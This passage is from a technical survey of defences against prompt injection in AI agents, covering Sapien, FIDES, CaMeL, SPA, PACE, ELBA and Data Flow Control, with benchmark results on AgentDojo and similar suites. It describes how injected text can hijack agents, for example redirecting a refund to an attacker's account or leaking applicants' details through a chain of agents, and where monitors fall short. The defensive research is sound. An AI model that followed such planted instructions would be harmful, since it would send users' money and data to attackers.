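Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without a policy in these tests. On AgentDojo, compared with no policy, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien, depending on the model, and up to two fewer with the tool list. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's success rate. In the runs with 20 tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 with Sapien and 45 without a policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

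The tool list did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, even though it restricts less. Because a list cannot limit how the agent uses a tool, the generator often withheld sensitive tools that the request did not mention. It also withheld `send_email` to prevent leaks in an AgentDojo task that asked the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The task failed because one item required a reply. Sapien left a hole and later permitted an email to the sender only.

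Sapien's own failures mostly arise because the generator writes the policy without seeing the data. In one task, a predicate expected the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, when the database had "London Luxury". In another, `verify_with_ai` rejected a change to a "standing order" for rent because the bank had stored it as a single payment. Other policies omitted a tool for reading. The calendar request, "Move my Thursday meetings to Friday and delete nothing," shows how easily that can happen:

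```
list_events(day="2026-12-10")@thursday
  . move_event(event=PREDICATE(was_listed),
               new_time=PREDICATE(on_friday))*
```

If `was_listed` looks up the meeting in `thursday.result`, the agent can move only Thursday's meetings. Progent could add this limit only by revising its policy. But the agent also cannot check Friday for clashes, because the policy lets it list only Thursday's meetings.

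When the monitor refuses a call, it returns the name of the failed argument and the predicate's code to the agent. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals concerned the action the user had asked for, such as changing a payment. If the predicate on that action is wrong, the agent has no other way to complete the task.

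### Waiting for the policy

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien took 148 seconds on average to write a policy for a Toolathlon task, compared with 28 seconds for the tool list. On AgentDojo, it took 43 to 100 seconds depending on the model, compared with 18 to 23 seconds for the tool list. Filling a hole added 74 to 196 seconds. The checks took less than a millisecond per step unless they involved a model.

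On long tasks, Sapien's policy reduces the number of turns the agent needs, which partly offsets the time spent writing the policy. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with Sapien and without a policy, it needed 19.9% fewer turns with Sapien, probably because the permitted sequence also serves as an outline of the work. The average Toolathlon task still took longer with Sapien, at 679 seconds compared with 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, where most tasks finish in three or four turns, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar requests, or letting the agent start as soon as the first stage of its policy is ready.

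## FIDES: labels that travel with data

To handle the results request, the policies described so far had to restrict the order of the agent's steps, fix the wording of Bob's invitation, or rely on a second model to spot health information in it. Information-flow control tracks the data instead. Software labels each piece of data, gives everything derived from it a label at least as strict, and checks the labels before the agent acts. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, applies this decades-old technique to AI agents.

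### Lattices and joins

Dorothy Denning gave the technique its mathematical form in 1976. Her labels form a lattice. They have an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive, and any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If a value *z* depends on *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*).

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), combines two lattices. In the first, for confidentiality, each label lists the people who may read the data. A label with fewer readers is stricter, so the join of two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If the user and Dr Lee may read one file, and the user and Bob may read another, only the user may read a text based on both.

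The second lattice is for integrity and has two labels, trusted and untrusted. Joining them gives untrusted, so a summary of a trusted report and a stranger's email is untrusted. Each piece of data in FIDES carries one label from each lattice.

The join doesn't depend on how much of each input survives in the output, so a paraphrase of the lab results gets the same label as the results.

### Explicit and implicit flows

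Copying or paraphrasing the results into a note is an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, the secret affects what the agent does, and someone can learn about the secret from the agent's actions, as Bob could from a quick coffee instead of a long lunch.

Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference, from 1982, rules out both kinds of flow by requiring that changing the secret data never changes anything an outsider can observe. Schneider's conditions imply that a mechanism monitoring a single run can't enforce exactly this property, only a stricter one. According to Costa and colleagues, for an agent that would essentially mean banning every call with publicly visible effects once any tool may have read a secret.

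FIDES aims for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take the steps that one run actually took, and treat them as a function *g* from the data at the start to the data at the end. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two sets of data differ only in their secret parts. Explicit secrecy requires that

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ ⇒ *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

Because *g* stays fixed, the definition doesn't cover what Bob could infer from the agent's choices, such as suggesting coffee instead of lunch. TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for phones, involves the same compromise.

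### What FIDES checks

In FIDES, tools label their results, either as a whole or field by field, so an email can have a trusted date and an untrusted body. The user's request normally starts as trusted and public. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next call, has a context made up of every message its model has read. The context's label is the join of those messages' labels. Anything the model writes gets this label, based on the same cautious assumption that underlies FORGE's arrows.

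Ordinary code then applies two rules:

- **Integrity:** a consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, may run only if the planner chose it in a trusted context.
- **Confidentiality:** data may go to a set of recipients *R* only if its permitted readers *S* include all of them, so *R* ⊆ *S*.

The integrity rule stops planted text from triggering a payment. The confidentiality rule limits what a hijacked agent can reveal, but it can't prevent the hijacking. For the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues assigned each tool one of three variants.

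| Example tools | Condition for running |
|---|---|
| Send money, delete an email, cancel or move an event | Trusted context |
| Send an email, create an event | Permitted readers or a trusted context |
| Add participants to an event | Permitted readers and a trusted context |

The "or" in the second row allows robust declassification. Declassification is a deliberate loosening of a label, and it is robust if an attacker cannot cause it. A prompt injection cannot control an agent that has read only trusted data, so FIDES lets such an agent send a secret to someone new, on the assumption that the user wanted that.

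This assumption suits "Send my lab results to my sister" but is wrong for the results request, in which the user said that Bob must not see the results. If the lab file counts as trusted, the "or" rule lets the agent paste the results into Bob's invitation. That request therefore needs the confidentiality rule on `create_event` without the exception.

### The results request in a single context

Suppose the lab file is trusted and only the user and Dr Lee may read it. Emails and invitations have to pass the confidentiality rule. If the planner reads everything itself, a run could go like this:

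| Proposed call | Permitted readers of the context | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Invite Bob: "Lunch at the Thai place?" | Everyone | Allowed |
| Read the lab file | Everyone | Allowed |
| Email Dr Lee a summary | User, Dr Lee | Allowed |
| Invite Bob again: "Lunch?" | User, Dr Lee | Refused |

FIDES blocks the last invitation even though it is harmless. The planner wrote "Lunch?" after reading the results, so the word carries the context's label, which doesn't list Bob as a permitted reader. The two halves of the request are unrelated, but they share one context and therefore one label. The bans in Rego and Dogwood also blocked the invitation, but they needed a rule about the order of the calls. In FIDES, the order matters only because the label changes.

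### Keeping the results hidden

FIDES can avoid the refusal by not showing the results to the planner. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name as an argument in a tool call. FIDES substitutes the data when it makes the call, and the data keeps its own label.

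To work with hidden text, the planner can send a question to a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable. Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, and CaMeL, the subject of the next section, builds on it too. The whole results request now takes four calls:

```
read_file("/health/lab_results.txt")              -> #read_file_0#
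query_llm("Summarise for a doctor", #read_file_0#) -> #query_llm_0#
send_email("lee@clinic.example", #query_llm_0#)
create_event("2026-12-11T13:00", "bob@home.example",
             "Lunch? I can book the Thai place.")
```

The summary inherits the lab file's label, so it can go to Dr Lee. The context stays public, so the planner can still write freely to Bob after the email has gone out. If the planner put `#query_llm_0#` in Bob's note, FIDES would block the call. Sapien could also leave the order and the wording open, but it would have to rely on a model to recognise health information. Costa and colleagues didn't test this use, because their experiments hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

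For some tasks, the planner needs information from the data hidden in variables. If the user wants the agent to schedule any meeting requested by email, the planner has to know whether such an email exists. It can reveal a variable's content, but the context then takes on the variable's label. It is safer to restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. FIDES can record the type of answer in the label, and a policy may then accept a single untrusted bit where it would reject untrusted text. The answer can still be wrong, but one bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions.

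### Results on AgentDojo

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no checks. Hiding untrusted data without enforcing rules reduced this to 21, close to the 20 that got past a defence in which a model first removes the tools the task doesn't need. When the rules were also enforced, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks.

That zero excludes cases the researchers judged not to be real injections, including blocked calls that AgentDojo counts as successes. Other attacks stayed within the rules, for example by adding a calendar event with no participants, or only changed the text the agent showed the user. The zero therefore means that every attack the rules forbade failed, as it should with a working monitor.

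The cost in useful work varied widely between AgentDojo's four settings. These are the percentages of tasks completed without attacks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES, with checks, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

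Costa and colleagues enforced all three variants at once, so they have no separate score for each, but the results by setting give some indication of their separate effects. In travel, where many tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as the readers are permitted, the basic agent lost no tasks to the checks. In banking, where payments and account changes require a trusted context, it lost more than half of its tasks.

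Hiding data recovered part of that loss, but it made results worse on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled them much better. Some losses are intentional. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent finds in the data, such as a file with payment instructions. If the file is untrusted, reading it makes the context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks the payment.

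The request "Refund the person who sent me money last week" exposes a gap in these rules. In the AgentDojo version, the integrity rule covers the decision to make a call but not the call's arguments. The planner could ask the quarantined model which account to refund, and a stranger's payment message could trick that model into answering with account 9931. The planner would then call `send_money` with the hidden answer while its context is still trusted, and FIDES would allow it. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that requires trusted arguments. That rule would stop this theft, but it would also stop Ann's refund if her details in the transaction list counted as untrusted.

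### Label creep

Joins can make labels stricter but never loosen them, so an agent may do less as it works, which is called label creep. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer two emails, one from Priya that contains sales figures and one from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. This prevents the agent from leaking the figures to Marco, but it also prevents the agent from answering Priya about her own email.

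Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that no sequence of further reads can clear a refusal based on trust or permitted readers. Researchers have instead tried keeping irrelevant labels out of the join, planning around the labels, and giving the agent ways to recover.

### Leaving out labels that had no influence

A model's answer may depend on only a few of the messages in its context. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for those messages and generates the answer again from them alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. If the model can produce "Lunch?" from the user's request without the lab results, the note is public and can go to Bob. The decision to send it at that moment may still depend on the results, so the method does not remove implicit flows. A related system, RTBAS, uses a judge model or the model's internal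 attention patterns to determine which labels to pass on, so an error in that step could remove a necessary label.

Ordinary programs are easier to observe than a model. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command line for agents that detects which files and websites a command actually reads and joins only their labels. It holds back file changes until the command finishes, then applies them only if the rules allow it or the user approves.

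FlowSh also stores each label with its file, so the label would follow the lab file through any number of copies, without the recursive rule that FORGE needs.

Kim and colleagues compared FlowSh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

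### Planning around labels

The planner in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it may read an untrusted file unnecessarily and make its own context untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds this information in a version called Prudentia. Its planner receives the context's label and each tool's rule, and it must give a justification before revealing a variable. For the results request, such a planner could invite Bob before revealing the results or keep them hidden throughout.

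Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a hidden text, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate call approvals. The planner can skip the endorsement if it has no consequential calls to make afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for secrets because whether sharing something is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approving each call accounts for that better.

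They also changed how to measure the cost. Earlier tests compared a checked agent, which gets no approvals, with an unchecked agent that can do anything. Many real agents ask the user before each consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals too. These are their AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals in completed tasks |
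|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Checks labels, hides nothing | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On this view, labels let an agent do more by itself. But Prudentia needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and cost roughly twice as much per task.

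The figures are also for a user who approves every legitimate action and rejects every attack. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. A careless endorsement could do more damage than a careless approval, because an endorsement covers every instruction in the text, including any an attacker has hidden there.

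### Recovering from a refusal

APPA gives the agent a way to continue after a refusal. Before a call runs, it also calculates the label the call would produce, which matters for tools that read and send in one step. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checked only the label in place before the call would detect the problem after the email had been sent.

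If a call would make the context's label stricter, APPA stops the call until the agent either accepts the stricter label or does the reading in a child branch. The branch starts as a copy of the agent's current state and can return only a value from a fixed list. For the results request, a child could read the lab file, email Dr Lee and return "sent" or "failed". The parent never reads the results, so it can still write to Bob. Even a hijacked child could not return the results to the parent, though it could falsely return "sent".

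The child branch helps only if the agent uses it before reading the file. Once the agent has read it, APPA offers other remedies. An authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) can approve one exact call without changing any label. A registered program can also produce a cleaned version of the data, for instance by removing personal details. The developer must define in advance what each authority and program may permit, and a hijacked model cannot extend those limits.

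Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes on office workflows and a security benchmark. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes in which APPA guarded the agent, and agents with APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks.

### Label spread among several agents

Dividing the work between several agents gives each its own context, but labels still spread when the agents exchange messages. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this spread without running a language model. The simulated agents are points in a network, and their tasks are random graphs in which some tool calls need the output of others. An agent that receives or forwards sensitive data keeps the sensitive label permanently.

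Sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of tool calls under a sensitive label by about five percentage points compared with direct links, and a ring raised it by about three. These figures are for five working agents and a task with 20 tool calls, four of them marked as sensitive. The label spread less in denser networks because fewer agents had to forward data they didn't need. Adding agents or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also reduced the spread, though no arrangement stopped it entirely. But in a fully connected network, the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents.

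Gregory and colleagues use the share of calls made under a sensitive label to estimate lost work. This overstates the loss, because it would include the email to Dr Lee, which the rules allow. The simulation also leaves out hidden variables and any way to loosen a label, so it measures only what the network's layout can achieve.

### Who writes the labels

All of these guarantees depend on correct labels, and FIDES assumes the labels are correct. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks plants text there, but a developer has no such list of future attacks. Costa and colleagues also treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely.

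Tool developers write most of the labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to have GitHub's tool server label everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private ones as private and trusted. Because private repositories are labeled trusted, anyone who can write to one can influence the agent. For other tools, Microsoft offers a gateway in which a developer describes each tool's output, writes a Python function that labels it, and chooses or writes a policy. If nobody has done this, software can infer cautious defaults, such as "untrusted" for tools that reach the open web and "private" for tools that require a login.

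The gateway's policies are written in Rego. One policy allows a chat message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the gateway asks the user. With labels in its input, a Rego rule can also check where a note's content came from, which it couldn't learn from the call history alone. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of the company's Agent Framework, so developers can already try this approach.

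The user's request supplies very little of this. A policy generator could use the results request to add Dr Lee to the lab file's readers. If the file was already private, the words about Bob don't change any label, but they do rule out the exception for trusted contexts. A generator that missed this could allow the results to be sent. The request also doesn't identify every place where the results are stored. An email from the clinic might contain the same figures, so labelling all health data in advance is safer than leaving the labelling to the generator.

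None of these systems uses a model to write labels from a request. Costa and colleagues mention labels and policies that vary with the request as future work, so there is no evidence yet of how reliable such a translation would be.

Some requests, such as "Move my Thursday meetings to Friday and delete nothing," supply no labels because they limit what the agent may do rather than where data may go. As long as the context is trusted, FIDES would let the agent delete every meeting in the calendar by mistake.

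## CaMeL: the request becomes a program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presented CaMeL, in which a model translates the user's request into a short program before any tool runs. The agent can make only the tool calls in that program. CaMeL also tracks where data came from, as FIDES does, but in FIDES the request contributes almost nothing to the rules.

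### Two models and an interpreter

Like FIDES, CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call a quarantined model, which has no tools, to turn untrusted text into a value of a fixed type, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program.

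This determines the agent's steps but not the data that passes through them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recounts an example from the CaMeL paper that exposed a flaw in his Dual LLM pattern. The user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. An attacker who edits the notes can't add a step to the program, but can trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address.

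CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The interpreter passes these tags, called capabilities, on to anything computed from that value. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a calendar event's permitted readers depend on its invitees, and its description may be trusted only if the user wrote it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, an ordinary Python function that checks the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. In Bob's case, the tags would show that the address came from the notes, and the system could ask the user to approve it.

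### The refund request as a program

For "Refund the person who sent me money last week," the privileged model could write:

```
payments = list_transactions("2026-11-30/2026-12-06")
incoming = [p for p in payments if p.direction == "in"]

if len(incoming) == 1:
    send_money(recipient=incoming[0].name,
               amount=incoming[0].amount)
else:
    print("I could not tell which payment to refund.")
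```

The data dependencies in this program express what the user meant. The program takes the recipient and the amount from the same payment in last week's list, so Max, who sent one cent, can't receive Ann's 40 dollars. The simple Sapien policy would have allowed this because it checked the name and the amount separately. The program also pays at most once. A stranger's message asking for refunds to account 9931 has no effect, because the program never uses the message field. If both Ann and Max sent money, the program pays nobody and leaves the choice to the user.

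But the model could also have written this:

```
refund = query_llm("Whom should I refund, and how much?",
                   payments, output=Refund)
send_money(recipient=refund.recipient, amount=refund.amount)
```

This program uses the same tools in the same order and looks like a reasonable translation. As in FIDES, a payment message could still make the quarantined model return account 9931, and only the policy for `send_money` can block that transfer.

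### Rules written before the request

Only the program is new for each request. Developers write the tool policies in advance, along with the code that tags each tool's results. For AgentDojo, CaMeL has 28 such policies. One of them lets `update_password` run only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A similar policy for payments would be:

```
def send_money_policy(recipient, amount):
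    if is_trusted(recipient) and is_trusted(amount):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The payment details are not trusted.")
```

Like the stricter rule in FIDES, this policy would stop Ann's refund if the transaction list counted as untrusted. The first program makes clear that the money should go to someone on the list, but the policy doesn't use this information. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that policies fixed before the request don't capture what the user asked for.

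A careful developer could tag each field of the list separately. The bank fills in the sender's name and the amount, so those could count as trusted, but the message would not. The policy would then allow the first program's refund and refuse the second's, because the quarantined model's answer depends on the messages. The CaMeL paper lists the work of writing and maintaining such policies among the system's limitations.

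CaMeL turns the four calls that FIDES needed for the results request into four lines of a program, and a policy on who may read data can again keep the summary out of Bob's invitation. The privileged model writes the invitation before anything has read the results, so Bob can't infer anything about them from the length of the lunch unless the program makes the length depend on the results.

### Checking the program before it runs

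Software can check a complete program for missing necessary calls before it runs, whereas a monitor can't make an agent finish its work. CaMeLoT translates a CaMeL program into a finite-state machine, then tests the machine against rules in temporal logic using a model checker, a tool that examines every path through the machine. One rule requires that after the agent opens a security ticket, it eventually resolves or escalates it. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and repairs the program.

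CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the request. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to check for suspicious transactions and change the password if it finds any. The resulting rule requires that the agent can still change the password after reading the transactions. A model chooses from ten kinds of obligation, such as "A must come before B", and ordinary code writes the formula. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, CaMeLoT identified exactly the required state-changing tools for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

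These checks cover the order of calls and the origin of arguments, but not facts known only at run time, such as who can read a particular file. The model checker also treats each condition in the program as if it could be true or false, so it may reject a safe program.

### Utility and security on AgentDojo

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests by other teams mostly supported the security claim but found a considerable loss of useful work.

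Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies and Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks, without attacks. Their results, regrouped by outcome, were:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed | Program allowed, but task not done | Other, mostly refused by a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 22 | 26 |

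A better planner might recover many of the 22 tasks in the fourth column, but it can do little about a policy that forbids what the user wants. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL on the Slack tasks with four stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks without policies, but only 4 to 6 with them.

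The program alone gives considerable protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL without policies. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable of the five, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for CaMeL. The most successful group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one model, but 28.1% and 36.1% of the time with two others. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. Injected text never reaches the privileged model, so attacks can succeed only through the values in planned calls or the branches the program takes. The high rates may therefore reflect the policies or the setup in that test.

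### When the next step depends on the data

Even without policies, CaMeL fails some tasks because it commits to a program too early. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures in their tests to this. An ordinary agent can read a result and then call another tool if it needs one, but CaMeL can take only the paths that the privileged model wrote into the program.

Even a simple request can cause this problem. For "Move my Thursday meetings to Friday and delete nothing," a program can list Thursday's events and move each one to the same time on Friday. It can't delete anything because it contains no call to `delete_event`. If a ten o'clock meeting would clash with a dentist's appointment on Friday, an ordinary agent would see this and find another time. But the model writes the CaMeL program without seeing the calendar, so it has to include a rule for clashes from the start.

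The program also has to process tool outputs in formats the model hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add each tool's full return format to its description to get reasonable results. In some runs, another agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different one, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planning seems to reduce the loss.

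CaMeL can't help when the data determines the whole task. For "Do the tasks in my to-do file," a program written in advance can't contain the right steps unless part of it is left open, as a Sapien policy allows. On AgentDyn, where more tasks depend on what the agent reads, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two models and 3.75% with the third. The same models completed 63% to 75% without a defence.

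*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of CaMeL that tries to anticipate more situations. It controls a computer by clicking and typing, so its programs must prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and windows that are already open. They averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL programs in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. More branches also give an attacker more opportunities. An advertisement disguised as a cookie banner can lead the program into a branch that clicks it, even though every step was in the plan.

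### Programs that call other agents

A program can also hand part of its work to another agent, and this can undo the separation between instructions and data. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The coordinating agent's program got the data from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated this request as its user's, so its privileged model read the summary. An instruction the researchers had planted in the database then led the agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

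The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, has separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool result out of the instruction, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the data. No attack succeeded in the tests. On AssetOpsBench, the extra restriction lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

### SPA: plans that last across requests

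Similar trouble can arise when a single agent reuses its earlier work. Suppose the user asks for an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." The planner has to know that the invoice exists, but reading it would expose the planner to any instructions inside. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner sees only a description of each stored result, such as its format and what it represents. The new plan can retrieve the result, which keeps the labels it had on Monday.

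SPA also replaces Python with a small planning language that has six kinds of steps, including tool calls, branches and loops. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had argued for a dedicated language because Python's dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect itself make programs harder to control. An SPA plan shows all dependencies, so ordinary code can check every flow before the first tool runs.

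The check covers decisions as well as data. If untrusted data determines whether a branch runs, every step in the branch counts as untrusted too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such a dependency. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if an email asks for a quick reply. If the email doesn't, `urgent` stays false and CaMeL may treat it as trusted, even though its value depended on the email.

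SPA applies one general flow rule to every tool, while CaMeL uses separately written policies, though a developer using SPA still sets each tool's labels. On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the label checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0.0% and the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Few attacks succeeded even without the label checks, so these tests can't show much benefit from them. The drawback is clear, because SPA rejected about half of the single-request plans, usually for passing an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input.

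The memory worked well. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 89.9% of the time with the checks on.

### PACE: permissions from the request

PACE does not use a fixed plan. The agent works in the usual loop and can react to what it reads, but PACE compiles the user's request into permissions, which it also calls capabilities. Unlike a capability in CaMeL, which is a tag on a value, a capability in PACE authorises an action within limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. Only the user's request can create or widen these permissions.

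Before each call, PACE checks whether the permissions cover everything the call would do. It also searches a graph of data flows for a path from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. The tested version allows any call the permissions cover, even if the path check would have blocked it.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, agents using PACE lost at most three percentage points of utility. On AgentDyn, they completed 61% to 74% of the tasks, whereas those using CaMeL completed almost none.

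Most of the protection seems to come from the permissions. In a separate test with one model on part of AgentDojo, the agent completed 76.8% of the tasks without a defence, 64.6% with the permission check and 13.6% with the path check. Either check alone stopped every attack, so the test doesn't show that tracking data paths makes the agent safer when permissions are already checked. On a similar part of AgentDyn, utility fell from 66.7% to 33.3% with the full PACE system, so the small losses on the full benchmarks may not hold for every mix of tasks. Li and colleagues also prepared policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark, and a general assistant would need the same for its own tools.

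### Language-Based Agent Control: the policy as a type

In Language-Based Agent Control, the agent also writes programs, but it can read data and then write more code. The policy is part of the programming language's type system, which classifies values and the operations a program may perform on them. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it doesn't fit the required type. Zhou and colleagues built their version, ELBA, in Haskell, a language whose types also show what a program can do to the outside world.

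For the refund request, a developer could offer the agent two functions:

```
listTransactions :: Period  -> BankIO [Payment]
refund           :: Payment -> BankIO ()
```

`BankIO` marks programs that may use only the bank's functions. The agent can't create a `Payment` itself, so it can refund only a payment that the bank has listed, and `refund` returns the listed amount to the sender. A message about account 9931 is text and can't become a `Payment`. The agent could still refund the wrong payment, or refund Ann twice, unless `refund` prevents it. As with CaMeL's policies, someone has to write these types before the request arrives.

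A program can also call a new agent and give it data to read. The new agent writes its own program, which must pass the same type check or a stricter one. It could therefore look at Friday's clash and choose another time without gaining access to any function that deletes events.

For rules that depend on what happens at run time, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that labels data much as FIDES does and stops actions that break the rules. With these rules in force, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 tasks and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. The two systems enforced different policies, so the larger gap with policies may come partly from that difference and not only from the freedom to write more code.

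Every model resisted all 105 Slack attacks in the ordinary test, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second test that forced any agent that read an injection to treat it as its task. In this second test, ELBA with policies stopped the attack in all 735 runs for each model, while up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL, mainly because it calls a model again whenever the next program depends on new data.

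## Data Flow Control: rules about which records a value came from

In CaMeL and ELBA, a developer has to write the data-flow rules before any request arrives. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University presented Data Flow Control, a language for such rules that comes from database research. In September they adapted it to agents and had a model write the rules for each request. This is the closest test so far of translating requests into limits on where values may come from.

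### Provenance in a database

*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes an agent that copies a user's credit-card receipts into a table of business expenses. The agent is allowed to read the receipts and write the expenses, so ordinary access control can't stop it from inventing an expense. A Data Flow Control rule can prevent this by requiring every new expense to come from a receipt.

The rule relies on row-level provenance, a record of which rows each new row came from. If a database produces the row "Red shirt" by joining supplier row *b*₁ with product row *p*₂, its provenance is *b*₁·*p*₂, because the result needed both. A plus sign marks alternative sources, or rows that the database added up. A total over *s*₁ and *s*₂, each joined with *t*₁, has the provenance

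*t*₁·*s*₁ + *t*₁·*s*₂ = *t*₁·(*s*₁ + *s*₂).

The database may compute either side, whichever is faster. If a rule depended on the number of inputs, that number would be four on the left and three on the right. Data Flow Control therefore defines its rules on the multiplied-out form, so the verdict doesn't depend on how the database ran the query.

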